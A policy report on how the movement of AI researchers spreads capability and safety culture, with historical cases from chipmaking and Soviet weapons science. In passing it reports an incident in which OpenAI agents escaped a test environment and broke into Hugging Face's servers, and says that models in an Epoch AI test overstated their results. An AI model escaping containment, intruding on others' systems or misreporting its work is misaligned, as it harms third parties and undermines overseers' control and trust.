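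Wang and colleagues find a small effect, with AI spillovers contributing around 0.5% to productivity. Their equation is log-log, so a company whose sources were twice as AI-intensive would have sales about a third of one percent higher. Earlier research attributes 2% to 3% to the same effect among ordinary IT workers. But IT workers make up about 2% of the workforce and AI workers only 0.2%, so Wang and colleagues conclude that AI spillovers are two to three times larger relative to the number of workers involved.

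They also report that the gain comes mainly from hiring out of "flat" firms, which have few layers of management, and "lean" ones, which experiment a lot. That would suggest some workplaces produce people whose skills travel better. The flatness result looks doubtful, because they measure flatness by dividing a firm's employees by its number of management levels, which their scheme caps at twelve. A firm with 100,000 employees therefore scores at least 8,300, and one with 100 employees can't score above 100, so the measure must largely reflect size. The gain may simply come from hiring out of big companies, perhaps because people there have more data and computers to learn on.

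The study mainly shows that the typical AI hire changes a company's output very little. It also doesn't settle what a frontier researcher is worth, because most of these companies buy or adapt AI for ordinary business, sales are a poor measure of the ability to build a dangerous model, and an average over thousands of hires reveals little about the best ones.

### Liang Mong-song

People in the chip industry talk about Liang Mong-song as the exceptional hire. He spent 17 years at TSMC, the Taiwanese company that makes most of the world's advanced chips, and became one of its senior research directors. He left in 2009, taught in South Korea, and formally joined Samsung, TSMC's main rival, in 2011. Early in 2015 Samsung began mass-producing chips with a "14-nanometre" process (smaller numbers mean newer generations), some months before TSMC mass-produced its equivalent. TSMC sued, and Taiwan's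 courts barred Liang from working for Samsung until the end of 2015.

In 2017 Liang became joint chief executive of SMIC, China's largest chipmaker, which was still struggling with the much older 28-nanometre generation. By the end of 2019 SMIC was producing 14-nanometre chips. A year later Liang threatened to resign over a boardroom appointment, and wrote to the board that his team had developed five generations of technology, from 28 to 7 nanometres, in about three years, which he said would take most companies ten or more. He had good reason to overstate his record during the dispute, but SMIC did go on to make 7-nanometre chips, and one was found in a Huawei phone in 2023.

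Two companies advanced quickly after hiring Liang, which is stronger evidence than a single case but still doesn't isolate his contribution. Samsung had been spending heavily and belonged to a research alliance led by IBM, so it might have reached 14 nanometres at about the same time without him. SMIC had the support of the Chinese state, and Liang wrote in his own letter that more than 2,000 engineers worked under him.

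The same letter also shows where a recruit's knowledge stops being useful. Liang wrote that work on the hardest parts of the 5- and 3-nanometre generations had begun, and that full development was waiting only for extreme-ultraviolet lithography machines. Only one company, based in the Netherlands, makes these machines, and American pressure had kept it from delivering any to China. Liang may have known what to do next, but SMIC could not do it in the normal way without the machines.

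### Secrets and skills in AI

The nearest equivalent of that machine in AI is a large number of chips. An AI researcher might bring two distinct things.

Some valuable secrets can be explained in a sentence. In September 2024 OpenAI released o1, a model that wrote out long chains of reasoning before it answered, without explaining how it had trained the model. The central idea was to give the model problems whose answers a computer can check, and reward it when it gets them right. An employee who left that month could have explained this to a new employer in one conversation, and it would have been worth a great deal. The secret lost its value about four months later, in January 2025, when DeepSeek released R1, which worked in a similar way, and published its method. How far DeepSeek worked out the idea unaided is disputed.

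o1 itself was a large hint to every competitor that this kind of training was worth trying. Similarly, Dennis remarks that everyone who has tried to build an atomic bomb since 1945 has known that it is possible, which the scientists of the Manhattan Project did not. A method might stay secret for longer if a company uses it only internally and releases no product that reveals it.

Other know-how, such as how to run a large training job, takes years to acquire. In *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024), Meta reports that a run on up to 16,384 chips suffered 419 unexpected interruptions in 54 days, about one every three hours. Most came from faulty hardware. Engineers have to restart the work without losing much of it, and when the model's progress slows, they must decide whether the cause is a bad chip, bad data or a bug, or whether nothing is wrong. Reading the paper does not teach anyone how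 to make that decision during a run.

A lot of knowledge falls between the two, because people could easily state it but nobody thinks to write it down. Carrigan describes how Iranian centrifuges kept flying apart at full speed until engineers discovered that technicians had assembled them with bare hands. A trace of sweat was enough to unbalance the rotor. An instruction to wear gloves is about as explicit as knowledge gets, and a visitor from a working plant would have noticed the bare hands at once. The Iranians lost a number of machines and probably weeks of work before they found the cause.

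Knowledge of failed experiments travels mostly in researchers' heads, since companies seldom publish what didn't work. Its transfer is also nearly impossible to police. A recruit who never proposes an idea that failed at their last job saves the new employer perhaps a month without disclosing anything.

### What compute allows

Suppose a laboratory tests an idea on 1,000 chips for three days. A company that can spare only 100 chips needs a month for the same test. Advice about which tests to skip is very valuable to that company because each one takes so long, though no advice can shorten the tests it still has to run. Skill at running tens of thousands of chips is hardly any use to it because it doesn't have that many.

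The following example uses invented numbers to show how these limits combine. Left alone, a follower would match the leading company's current model in nine months, after six months of experiments and a three-month final training run. The final run would take four months without a trick that the leader has kept secret, but the trick will leak in month 6 whatever happens.

The follower hires one of the leader's researchers, who can rule out half of the planned experiments. The experiments then end in month 4, two months earlier than planned. The saving would be three months, but two large test runs must run one after the other on the follower's own chips, and together they take four months, whoever is in charge.

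| What the recruit brings | Experiments end | Final run | Model ready | Time gained |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No recruit | Month 6 | 3 months | Month 9 | None |
| Only the trick | Month 6 | 3 months | Month 9 | None |
| Only the skill | Month 4 | 4 months | Month 8 | 1 month |
| Both | Month 4 | 3 months | Month 7 | 2 months |

The trick alone saves the follower no time, because the follower would have learned it by the time it could use it. The trick helps only if the recruit can also get the company ready before the leak. If the trick had leaked in month 2 instead, the recruit's skill alone would have saved the full two months. If it had never leaked, the follower would have needed ten months without the recruit, and hiring the recruit would have saved three.

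With other numbers the gain could be much larger, especially for a company with plenty of chips and little experience. The example also covers only one model. By the next model, the trick will be common knowledge, but the recruit will still have the skill and will have taught some of it to colleagues. In the long run, this transfer of skill is probably the larger effect of a senior hire, and an official who asks only about stolen secrets would miss it.

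### People or distillation?

A company that wants to catch up can also use distillation, which the American security agencies' advisory of September 2026 called the core of the six Chinese companies' strategy. Reuters reported in November that opinions differ more in private. One unnamed American official said Washington considers distillation the main reason Chinese models have narrowed the gap, while two people familiar with the Chinese developers described it as one factor among several. In talks in July, Chinese officials had reportedly defended it as a standard technique.

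Both accounts come from people with an interest in them, since an official who wants stricter controls on access will tend to stress what Chinese companies take, while people close to those companies will tend to stress the companies' own work. Neither side has given a figure. If the official is right, hiring from American laboratories can't be the main reason, which would fit with DeepSeek's largely home-trained staff. If the other two are right, hiring might be one of the remaining factors, along with published research, better chips and the work of Chinese researchers who never went abroad.

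Distillation quickly gives a developer some of an existing model's capabilities without anyone having to move. It works only while the developer can query the stronger model, and it does not by itself teach the developer how to make the next advance. Hiring a researcher brings less that is usable on the first day but may help the company make advances of its own. The two routes also work well together, because distillation requires a developer to choose the questions, filter the answers and train a decent base model on them, which an experienced recruit knows how to do.

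An armed group that wants one harmful capability would find it simpler to download an open-weight model than to recruit researchers, because it would need no pre-training team or large cluster. Recruiting matters most to an organisation that intends to keep building at the frontier, which means a state or a well-funded company.

If distillation explains most of the catching up, blocking a hire delays a follower by less than the example above suggests, because the follower can still get part of the same result through distillation. Experienced people will become more valuable to everyone who had relied on distillation if the companies that supply the models learn to stop it.

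### When AI does the research

All of this assumes that frontier research needs human judgement. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, tested that assumption in *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* (October 2026). It asked AI models to invent a training method as good as a recent human one they had not seen, and paid for thousands of dollars' worth of experiments. OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol achieved 15% of the human method's gain, and Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 achieved 2%. Both overstated their results, an error that an experienced colleague would presumably have caught.

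Two newer models that had already learned of the method did better but still did not fully solve the task. This looks a little like the Soviet team's experience with Fuchs's diagram, since in both cases having the answer was not enough to make it work. The comparison is weak because it rests on a single task, and the companies have released stronger models since.

METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, has published evidence that seems to support the opposite conclusion. In *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (November 2026), it analysed OpenAI's records of how well its base models predict unseen parts of the company's own code. Prediction error has fallen about seven times faster since early 2026 than from 2022 through 2025, whereas the usual scaling laws imply a slowdown. OpenAI wrote that AI could conceivably bring an avalanche of advances in pre-training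 as soon as 2027.

The two findings are compatible because Epoch AI measured what models can do without a human researcher, while METR measured what a whole company achieved with its researchers, chips and AI tools together. Prediction error can't show which of these was responsible. If people are directing the AI and picking out its good ideas, experts are worth more than before because each one gets more done. A rival that hires one also gains more, as long as it has comparable AI tools and enough chips to run them. If unreleased models are making the advances largely by themselves, experts are already becoming less important. The Epoch AI result makes the first explanation somewhat more likely for the period it covers, but that result could be out of date within months.

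Faster progress changes the value of what a departing researcher knows, even if people remain in charge. A list of last year's failed experiments goes out of date sooner. But a follower nine months behind now lacks far more than one nine months behind in 2024, so a recruit who saves it two months helps it make up more progress than before.

The polymerase chain reaction, a way of copying DNA, is an older example of a skill that stopped depending on people. Dennis describes how a laboratory could at first do it only if it employed a technician with "golden hands", until manufacturers built the procedure into a machine that laboratories could buy. Something similar would happen to frontier AI if a model learned to judge which experiments are worth running. An official who wanted to contain that judgement would have to guard the model's weights, which a thief can copy in full, unlike the knowledge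 in a bomb designer's head.

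## Does the movement of researchers spread safety culture or weaken it?

A researcher who has learned which experiments to skip may also have learned when to hold back a model and how much evidence to ask for before a release. If researchers who move keep those habits as reliably as they keep their technical skill, a government might accept some spread of capability in return for more careful developers.

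Optimists think that researchers who change employers take norms, methods and contacts with them, and that their new colleagues pick these up. A more pessimistic view draws on the economist Albert Hirschman's *Exit, Voice, and Loyalty* (1970). When an organisation gets worse, people can leave, which Hirschman called exit, or stay and complain, which he called voice. He worried that the people who care most about quality tend to leave first, although they would have complained most effectively. He thought Nigeria's railways stayed bad even after lorries began to compete with them because the customers most likely to complain had switched to the roads. In AI, this would mean that cautious researchers leave, their old employer loses its internal critics, and a competitor gains their know-how.

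A single move can spread safety culture to one company while weakening it at another. Suppose that two companies each decide on releases by a majority vote of five senior people, three of them cautious at the first company and one at the second. If a cautious voter from the first company swaps places with an incautious one from the second, each company has two cautious voters. The total number of cautious voters is unchanged, but they can no longer block a release at either company. If the companies had started with four and two cautious voters, the same swap would have given both a cautious majority. Real companies seldom vote, but the effect of a move still depends on whether the person mattered more in the old job or the new one.

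### The founders of Anthropic

Dario Amodei, OpenAI's vice president of research, left in December 2020, and several colleagues left around then or in the following months. They started Anthropic in 2021. Anthropic is usually said to have seven founders, all from OpenAI, though *Pathways to AGI* (Fletcher and Vu Khan, 2026) also calls the former OpenAI engineer Ben Mann a co-founder. The group had led much of the work on GPT-3, then OpenAI's most capable model, so they took a great deal of capability with them.

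The founders who left OpenAI to start Anthropic seem to have taken some caution with them too. Anthropic had a working chatbot by the summer of 2022 and held it back, partly for fear of speeding up competition. OpenAI released ChatGPT that November, and Anthropic released Claude in March 2023. The founders had followed their norm at some disadvantage to themselves, but the race they feared began anyway.

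Their influence on written policy lasted longer. In September 2023 Anthropic published its Responsible Scaling Policy, a promise to test models for particular dangers and to have safeguards ready before building stronger models. Anthropic credited advice from the nonprofit now called METR, which Beth Barnes started after leaving OpenAI in 2022, according to 金融界's *年薪50万美元都招不到人，AI安全行业陷入人才短缺困境* (2026). OpenAI published a similar document, the Preparedness Framework, three months later. So people who had left OpenAI helped to design a practice that OpenAI then adopted, which is about the best evidence that the movement of researchers spreads safety culture.

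The practice also spread to companies that had not hired a group of safety staff from OpenAI. Two of them, Naver of South Korea and G42 of the United Arab Emirates, were among sixteen companies that promised at a summit in Seoul in May 2024 to publish frameworks of this kind. A framework is explicit knowledge that anyone can copy, but a company may need experienced people to decide to obey it when a release is late and a test result is ambiguous.

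OpenAI lost critics in 2021, but it also gained Jan Leike, who joined from DeepMind that January to lead its work on alignment, or getting models to do what their developers intend. One of the main methods was to reward a model for the answers that people prefer. Leike and Amodei had both helped to develop this method in 2017 as safety research, but it also made ChatGPT pleasant enough to sell. A recruit who brings a safety method may therefore also improve the company's products.

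Anthropic's founding has a clear drawback for nonproliferation because it added a frontier developer. The benefit depends on what the founders would have achieved by staying, which nobody can observe.

### The end of the Superalignment team

OpenAI set up its Superalignment team in July 2023 to work out how to control AI systems much smarter than people. Jan Leike and Ilya Sutskever, a co-founder of OpenAI, led the team, which was promised a fifth of the computing power the company had secured by then. Both men left in May 2024, and OpenAI dissolved the team. Leike wrote that safety had lost out to "shiny products" (Goldman and Kahn, 2024, *Top OpenAI researcher resigns, saying company prioritized 'shiny products' over AI safety*). Sam Altman, the chief executive, and Greg Brockman, the president, replied that making a new technology safe for the first time "isn't easy" (Axios, 2024, *OpenAI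 forced to give safety reassurances as top leaders exit*).

At least seven people working on the safety of very advanced AI left OpenAI between November 2023 and May 2024, according to The Decoder, which cited a report by Vox. Two of them were dismissed over alleged leaks. Daniel Kokotajlo, who had resigned, told Fortune (2024) that about 30 people at OpenAI had worked on such problems and that only about 16 remained by August.

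Leike joined Anthropic within the month. He announced that his new team would work on supervising models whose output people can't easily check, using weaker models to train stronger ones, and automating alignment research. The Superalignment team had worked on all three, so almost the whole research programme moved to a competitor.

Others who left the same group took different paths. Sutskever founded Safe Superintelligence, a company that also aims to build superintelligence. Leopold Aschenbrenner, one of the two people OpenAI dismissed, wrote a long essay urging the United States to reach superintelligence before China, then started an investment fund. John Schulman, who had taken over alignment at OpenAI, went to Anthropic in August 2024 but moved to Thinking Machines Lab the following February, according to Obsolete's *Top OpenAI Catastrophic Risk Official Steps Down Abruptly*. He therefore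 had only about six months to influence how a company of hundreds behaves.

OpenAI's board responded within weeks by forming a Safety and Security Committee that included Altman (Fortune, 2024). The departures continued. Miles Brundage, who led a team preparing for advanced AI, left in October 2024 after more than six years and wrote in his newsletter that the company had increasingly limited what he could publish, according to Fortune. When the safety researcher Rosie Campbell left soon afterwards, she mentioned "the loss of so many people who shaped our culture", as quoted in Futurism's *I've been unsettled by some of the shifts over the last year*. Her remark closely fits Hirschman's account, since earlier exits had contributed to hers.

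OpenAI nonetheless continued to publish safety research. In the summer of 2025, OpenAI and Anthropic tested each other's models and published the results. It may have helped that Leike and others had worked at both companies.

### What leavers can say

Hirschman's critic can at least speak out when leaving, but OpenAI's contracts had made that expensive. In May 2024 Vox revealed that the company had asked departing employees to promise never to criticise it, and had threatened to cancel shares they had already earned if they refused. The agreement also forbade them to mention the promise. Kokotajlo refused to sign and thought he had given up about 85% of his family's wealth. Within days of the report, OpenAI dropped the terms and released most former employees from them. Altman said that the company had never taken back anyone's shares and that he was embarrassed by the clause.

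When a critic leaves under such a contract, the old employer loses their criticism and no one else gets to hear it. Colleagues who stay can't learn why the person left, and a new employer may get only the person's technical knowledge. In June 2024, eleven current and former OpenAI employees and two from Google DeepMind complained in an open letter that confidentiality agreements stopped them from voicing concerns, according to Platformer's *What aren't the OpenAI whistleblowers saying?*. They asked the companies to stop using non-disparagement terms and to let staff raise risks with boards, regulators and independent experts.

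California has since written part of this into law. Its Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, in force since January 2026, bars frontier developers from punishing certain safety employees who report a specific and substantial danger of catastrophe. The largest developers must also run an anonymous internal reporting channel. The act protects reports to the state's attorney general, federal authorities and people inside the company with authority over the problem, but does not give the same protection to employees who talk to a journalist or an outside evaluator. California also refuses to enforce non-compete clauses, so a researcher there may be freer to join a rival than to explain why.

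Jacob Coxon quit Anthropic after four months, gave up his equity and, in September 2026, warned on X that the people building AI believed it could kill everyone by 2030, Solender (2026) reported in *Congress gripped by AI panic after doomsday warnings*. He had spent about three years on pre-training at OpenAI and Anthropic, and his post drew more than 100 million views within days, according to The News International's *Anthropic insider's viral resignation reaches congress* (2026). Several of his former colleagues publicly agreed with him while still in their jobs. Hirschman had seen something similar in East Germany in 1989, when seeing people leave emboldened others to protest. He concluded that exit and voice can strengthen each other, which his book had mostly treated as unlikely.

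Staff at different companies can also speak out together without changing jobs. In July 2026, more than a thousand employees of leading AI companies signed a letter calling for slower development of the most advanced models.

### Three dismissals at OpenAI

The signatories called such a slowdown "pacing". According to NPR's *Fired OpenAI employees question the company's commitment to safety* (2026), the term came from Jasmine Wang, a programme manager on OpenAI's safety team. About two months later, OpenAI dismissed Wang and two researchers, Tomek Korbak and Mikita Balesni.

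Korbak and Balesni brought a norm with them to OpenAI. In July 2025, when Korbak worked at the British government's AI Security Institute and Balesni at the evaluator Apollo Research, they were lead authors on a paper urging developers to keep models' written reasoning readable so that people could monitor it. Researchers from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind also signed it. OpenAI later hired both men, and Balesni worked with other companies on OpenAI's commitments to preserve that kind of monitoring, Chan (2026) reported in *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks*.

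They then helped to investigate an incident in July 2026, when a group of OpenAI's agents escaped from a test environment and broke into the servers of Hugging Face, a site where developers share models. OpenAI let METR and Redwood Research, another safety organisation, examine internal records, and Korbak was their technical contact. Barnes's organisation, METR, was now inspecting the company she had left in 2022.

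OpenAI says a thorough investigation found that the three had broken clear policies on handling sensitive information. The company told NPR that each had done so more than once, and that the violations went beyond their work with an outside evaluator. It denied that the firings had to do with raising concerns, and it has not published the evidence.

The three dispute this. Korbak says a manager told him he was fired for how he had communicated with METR, but gave no details and put nothing in writing. "Talking to METR was my job," he wrote (quoted in Forlini, 2026, *Controversy swirls at OpenAI over 'abrupt' firing of safety team members*). Balesni says the company accused him of talking too much to outside safety organisations, and he denies sharing its intellectual property. Wang says OpenAI faulted her for reading an executive's email. She says the company had given her access to it for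 recruiting, and that she had asked the IT staff to remove that access. All three also deny having told a news site about problems with monitoring OpenAI's latest model.

Outsiders can't settle who is right, but the two accounts overlap. *OpenAI entlässt drei Sicherheitsforscher* (Cornelißen, 2026) reports that OpenAI's first statement also connected the matter to work with an outside organisation that evaluates models. A similar dispute arose over Aschenbrenner's firing in 2024. By his account, which Zvi Mowshowitz discusses in *OpenAI #8*, the "leak" he was fired for was a document on safety that he had shared with outside researchers for comment. A safety researcher has to give an evaluator enough detail to be useful, and a company has secrets to protect, so it will sometimes be unclear what can be shared, even when everyone is honest.

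The effect on employees who stayed may not depend on who is right, since they can't tell either. An employee who knows only that three colleagues lost their jobs after working with outsiders has good reason to say less to outsiders. The three warned of this in their letter. OpenAI replied that it agreed with their recommendations and would keep bringing in evaluators. A fair test of that would be whether it gives METR as much access to the next incident.

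David Robinson, who says he led the writing of OpenAI's safety reports for major launches, resigned at about the same time, though nobody has reported a connection. After three and a half years there, he described himself as one of the company's longest-serving employees, according to Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI Safety Employee Resigns, Saying the Company's 'Culture Is Broken'* (2026). If he is right, very few people at OpenAI remember how it made decisions before ChatGPT.

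### Evidence beyond individual cases

No study isolates the effect of researchers' movement on safety culture at AI companies. The available numbers describe things that happen alongside it.

SignalFire, a venture capital firm, estimated in a 2025 report on technology workers that 80% of Anthropic's employees were still there two years after joining, compared with 78% at Google DeepMind, 67% at OpenAI and 64% at Meta. It also found that engineers were eight times as likely to leave OpenAI for Anthropic as to go the other way. Anthropic's stronger reputation for safety may not explain these figures. Google DeepMind kept its employees nearly as well without that reputation, and Anthropic's shares were rising fast, which could have attracted people. The figures also cover all kinds of staff, and few engineers who changed jobs worked on safety.

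Kokotajlo's estimate of thirty people implies that about 4% of OpenAI's roughly 770 employees worked on the risks of advanced AI in November 2023. By September 2024 the company had about 1,700 employees. Growth alone would have cut the share to just under 2%, and the departures cut it further, to just under 1%. So hiring elsewhere in the company diluted the group about as much as the resignations did. These figures depend on one former employee's idea of who counted, and OpenAI would count more people. Still, a company can lose a safety culture without any resignations if it hires faster than newcomers can absorb that culture.

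OpenAI and Anthropic both loosened their published safety commitments, although OpenAI had lost many of its best-known safety researchers while Anthropic had hired some of them and kept its founders. In April 2025 OpenAI revised its Preparedness Framework to say that it might relax its requirements if a rival released a high-risk model without comparable safeguards. In February 2026 Anthropic dropped its promise to stop training stronger models unless it could show in advance that its safeguards were adequate, and cited its competitors' progress. Competition explains these changes better than the movement of staff does, though Anthropic might have loosened its policy sooner with different people.

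The best evidence that colleagues pass on norms comes from finance. *Is Fraud Contagious?* (Dimmock, Gerken and Graham, 2018) studied American financial advisers whose firms merged. A merger gives people colleagues they did not choose, which avoids the problem that dishonest people may seek each other out. An adviser was 37% more likely to commit misconduct after a merger if the new colleagues had a record of it. This shows that bad habits spread between colleagues. Good habits might too, but caution usually puts a company at some disadvantage, whereas misconduct is profitable, at least for a while, so there is no reason to expect good habits to spread as easily.

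A similar study of AI companies would need to look at researchers who moved for reasons unrelated to safety, such as an acquisition or a failed visa application. It would also need a measure of the companies' behaviour, perhaps how often they delay a release after a bad test result, but companies don't publish that.

### The White House deadline

Demand for safety specialists is about to rise. On 29 September 2026 OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia and xAI (part of SpaceX) signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, a set of voluntary safety commitments, according to Hiscott and Hendrycks (2026), in *AISN #83*. On 3 December the White House announced a timetable. By 31 December each company is to form an internal team to monitor the safety of its models and hire an outside auditor. By 31 January 2027 it should have minimum standards for internal controls and, if possible, a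 board committee that has met to review compliance. The auditors have no deadline for finishing their work, according to Stan (2026), in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to 'monitor model safety'*.

Companies can appoint a team in four weeks, but they can't train one that quickly. Several signatories already have safety groups and may simply rename one, because the announced terms don't set a minimum team size. The terms do call for companies to give oversight staff enough authority, but the White House announced no means of enforcement, Duball reported in *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments*.

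If the companies take the commitments seriously, they will compete for very few people. METR, the organisation that OpenAI chose to investigate its worst incident, has 35 staff. It offers up to $503,000 a year, and Barnes says a shortage of talent, not of money, limits its growth. If each of the six companies wanted ten more experienced people and each auditor needed another ten, they would need 120 people in total, more than three times METR's staff. Irwin (2026) reported in *Independent AI auditors have a recruitment problem* that the shortage of skilled people is already the main obstacle to independent auditing, and supporters of such auditing warn that training more may take longer than many people realise.

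Job advertisements are a misleading guide to the supply of safety expertise. Vacancies in "AI safety" rose by 91% in a year, according to LinkedIn figures that the Ukrainian site InternetUA published in October. The examples include analysts who enforce child-safety rules and compliance managers. This work is useful, but it does not prepare someone to judge whether a model is hiding what it can do.

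In the short run, most experienced recruits will have to come from other safety jobs. If a researcher leaves METR, an auditor, for Meta's new team, Meta gains a critic, but whoever audits Meta may have fewer people able to question what that team reports. Universities also risk losing researchers this way. Frazier (2026), in *Why We Opted Not to Work at the AI Labs*, warns that society could lose the expertise it needs to govern what the companies build.

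Scarcity could also help the specialists. Hirschman argued that complaints carry more weight when the person complaining can credibly leave, as a safety researcher with several other offers can. But OpenAI dismissed three such people in a tight labor market, so a company that considers someone untrustworthy may not care how hard they are to replace.

### Safety work in China

Nobody has counted how many of China's AI safety researchers trained or worked abroad. The careers of eight prominent figures give some idea, though a list of people with international reputations probably overrepresents returnees.

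| Person | Role in AI safety | Doctorate | Returned to China |
|---|---|---|---|
| Andrew Yao | Computer scientist at Tsinghua; helps convene international dialogues | Harvard, Illinois | 2004 |
| Xue Lan | Policy scholar at Tsinghua; chairs a government expert committee on AI | Carnegie Mellon | 1996 |
| Zhang Yaqin | Former president of Baidu, now at Tsinghua | George Washington | 1999 |
| Zhou Bowen | Directs the Shanghai AI Laboratory | Colorado | 2017 |
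| Yang Yaodong | Leads alignment research at Peking University | University College London | About 2022 |
| Zeng Yi | Heads a Beijing institute for AI safety and governance | Beijing University of Technology | Not applicable |
| Huang Minlie | Builds safety tests at Tsinghua | Tsinghua | Not applicable |
| Yang Min | Tests at Fudan whether models can copy themselves | Fudan | Not applicable |

Five of the eight took doctorates abroad, but all five had returned before Anthropic published the first framework in 2023, and none had worked at OpenAI or Anthropic. They can't have brought home the habits of an American frontier laboratory. They did have scientific standing and foreign friends, which mattered later. Since 2023 Yao and Zhang have met repeatedly with Western scientists such as Yoshua Bengio and Stuart Russell at the International Dialogues on AI Safety. In Beijing in March 2024 the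 participants agreed on "red lines" that AI systems should not cross, including copying themselves without human approval.

Chinese companies have mostly adopted safety practices through routes other than the movement of researchers. In December 2024, seventeen of them, including DeepSeek, signed safety commitments similar to the Seoul commitments. When DeepSeek published its R1 model in *Nature* in 2025, it added safety information in response to the reviewers. DeepSeek's staff largely trained in China, so the company had few returning researchers who might have prompted this disclosure instead.

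Recent returnees from frontier companies are the more direct test, but there is little evidence about them. Nothing public shows whether Yao Shunyu or Yonglong Tian took OpenAI's safety practices to Tencent. Both were hired to build models, and a chief scientist who wanted slower releases might find that hard to justify to his employer. Yao Shunyu studied in the elite programme at Tsinghua that Andrew Yao founded, so he could have encountered the case for caution there, before he went to America.

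Suspicion of Chinese researchers may push them away from safety-conscious employers. A different Yao Shunyu, a physicist, left Anthropic for Google DeepMind in September 2025. He wrote that about 40% of his reason for leaving was that he strongly disagreed with Anthropic's statements about China, which it had listed among "adversarial nations".

Ideas about safety can cross a border without anyone changing jobs. Emanuel Adler's *The Emergence of Cooperation* (1992) studies the American strategists and scientists who developed the theory of nuclear arms control around 1960. He calls them an epistemic community, a network of experts who share beliefs about how something works and what policy should follow. They argued, for example, that missile defences could make war more likely, because each side would build more missiles to get through them. Members advised the Kennedy administration or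 joined it, and their ideas became American policy. They also explained these ideas to Soviet scientists at the Pugwash conferences, where researchers from both blocs met privately.

In 1967 the Soviet premier, Alexei Kosygin, rejected the American argument against missile defences and called defence moral. Five years later the Soviet Union signed a treaty limiting them. Its leaders also feared America's technical lead in such systems, so it is hard to say how much the argument contributed.

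The scientists Adler described stayed in their own countries, where their governments were used to listening to them. Xue Lan and Andrew Yao have similar influence in China, and a researcher who emigrated to California would probably lose it. The scientists' approach also spread an understanding of the danger without giving the other side a bomb designer, whereas a company that recruits from OpenAI gains technical expertise even if it doesn't want the recruits' caution. Proposals for joint safety research between the United States and China also depend on sharing safety knowledge without sharing capabilities. This is harder in AI because some safety methods, such as the training on human feedback that made ChatGPT pleasant to use, also make models more capable.

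## What did the science centers for Soviet weapons scientists do, and did they work?

When the Soviet Union broke up in December 1991, many of its weapons scientists no longer had a government that paid them. Several hundred Soviet institutes had worked on missiles and on nuclear, chemical and biological weapons. *Weapons of Mass Destruction* (2001), a report by the US General Accounting Office (GAO), cites estimates that these institutes had employed between 30,000 and 75,000 senior weapons scientists. GAO, now called the Government Accountability Office, audits federal programmes for Congress.

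At Arzamas-16, one of the two Soviet laboratories that designed nuclear weapons, research funding fell to about a quarter of its 1980s level, according to the National Research Council's *An Assessment of the International Science and Technology Center* (1996). Managers put everything they could into salaries, but the staff still lived in poverty. Conditions were similar at the other laboratory, Chelyabinsk-70. Its director, Vladimir Nechai, killed himself in 1996, when his employees had gone more than five months without pay and were "close to starvation", according to PONARS Eurasia, a network of scholars who study the region.

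Western governments feared that people in this position would sell their skills to Iran, Iraq, North Korea or a terrorist group. The biological programme was especially worrying. By 1987 it could produce 200 kilograms of dried anthrax or plague bacteria a week, according to Issues in Science and Technology's *Bioweapons from Russia*. Russia's president, Boris Yeltsin, did not officially admit it existed until April 1992.

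The United States offered visas to some of these scientists, and its weapons laboratories began exchange visits with the Russian ones. But the main response was *redirection*, paying weapons experts to do civilian work so that they neither build weapons nor sell their skills. The policy was unusual because the United States and its allies paid Russia's designers to stay in Russia. A government that cared only about staying ahead of Russia might instead have hired the best designers and let the laboratories decay.

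### Two centers and a slow start

In November 1992 the United States, the European Union, Japan and Russia signed an agreement to create the International Science and Technology Center (ISTC) in Moscow. Ukraine did not want to depend on a center in Moscow, so in 1993 it agreed with the United States, Canada and Sweden to set up a smaller one in Kyiv, the Science and Technology Center in Ukraine.

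For more than a year, the ISTC could not pay anyone. In *Science in the Pursuit of Peace*, Alessi and Lehman (1998) partly blame the time it took to translate the agreement into every official language of the EU. Meanwhile, Yeltsin's quarrel with the Russian parliament grew so bitter that parliament refused to consider the agreement. Victor Alessi was the center's first American board member and Ronald Lehman chaired its board, so they knew this history firsthand but also had reason to defend the center. The ISTC opened in March 1994 under a provisional arrangement, and the Kyiv center funded its first projects in 1995.

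By March 2001 the two centers had received $328.5 million for projects, $283.2 million of it for the Moscow center. The United States provided just under half of the total, the EU about a third and Japan 11%. Russia provided the Moscow building and local staff, did not tax the grants, and kept paying for the scientists' housing and health care. Alessi and Lehman think this arrangement helped the ISTC survive the anti-American mood of the later 1990s, because Russia was a voting partner, not just an aid recipient.

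### One grant, step by step

One team at Arzamas-16 used an ISTC grant to develop a laser method of finding leaks in gas pipelines. As GAO and Alessi and Lehman describe the process, an application like that one went through the following steps:

1. The institute wrote a proposal that named the participants and their specialities, and sent it to the Russian government. Russia could refuse it. If Russia approved, it also certified which participants were senior weapons scientists.
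2. The ISTC checked the work plan and sent the proposal to the funding governments.
3. In Washington, officials from several departments asked whether the institute worked with countries such as Iran and whether the research could help anyone build weapons. They rejected a rocket that would launch several satellites at once, because it could also have launched several warheads.
4. American scientists judged the quality of the research. The United States normally wanted senior weapons scientists to make up at least half of the team.
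5. The departments chose which projects to support. For one board meeting in March 2001 they reviewed 148 proposals, found that 92 met their criteria, and funded 31.
6. The ISTC's governing board, on which all the funders sat, approved the project. ISTC staff then agreed a detailed plan and budget with the team.
7. The team reported on its spending every quarter. Once the ISTC had checked the report, it paid each participant directly, into a personal bank account. The institute could receive up to 10% of the project's cost for overheads such as heating.
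8. At least once during the project, ISTC staff spent a day at the institute, where they interviewed participants in private and compared timesheets with the financial reports. Auditors from the US Defense Department visited a sample of projects.

The typical project cost about $300,000 and lasted two and a half years. Projects included work on cancer drugs, nuclear reactor safety and cleaning up pollution.

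Paying scientists directly was probably the most important feature of the design. Otherwise, the director of a bankrupt institute would have been tempted to spend the money on repairs, and the tax office would have taken a share. One grant holder told the National Research Council's committee that the ISTC, unlike many Russian institutions, was not corrupt.

The audits mostly found small problems. Some scientists claimed more than the maximum of 220 days a year. Others copied the planned number of days onto their timesheets, although they had usually worked longer. In the most serious violation found by the Ukrainian center's own staff, a scientist charged for days he spent in hospital, and he paid the money back. But the agreements entitled institutes to 20 to 35 days' notice of a visit, which gave dishonest institutes time to prepare.

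### Part-time grants and weapons work

Senior scientists earned $20 to $22 a day, tax-free, when the average wage was about $4 a day in Russia and $2 in Ukraine. Few worked on the projects full time. Of the 6,544 senior scientists on US-funded projects in 2000, almost half worked 50 days or fewer and only about 3% worked 200 days or more.

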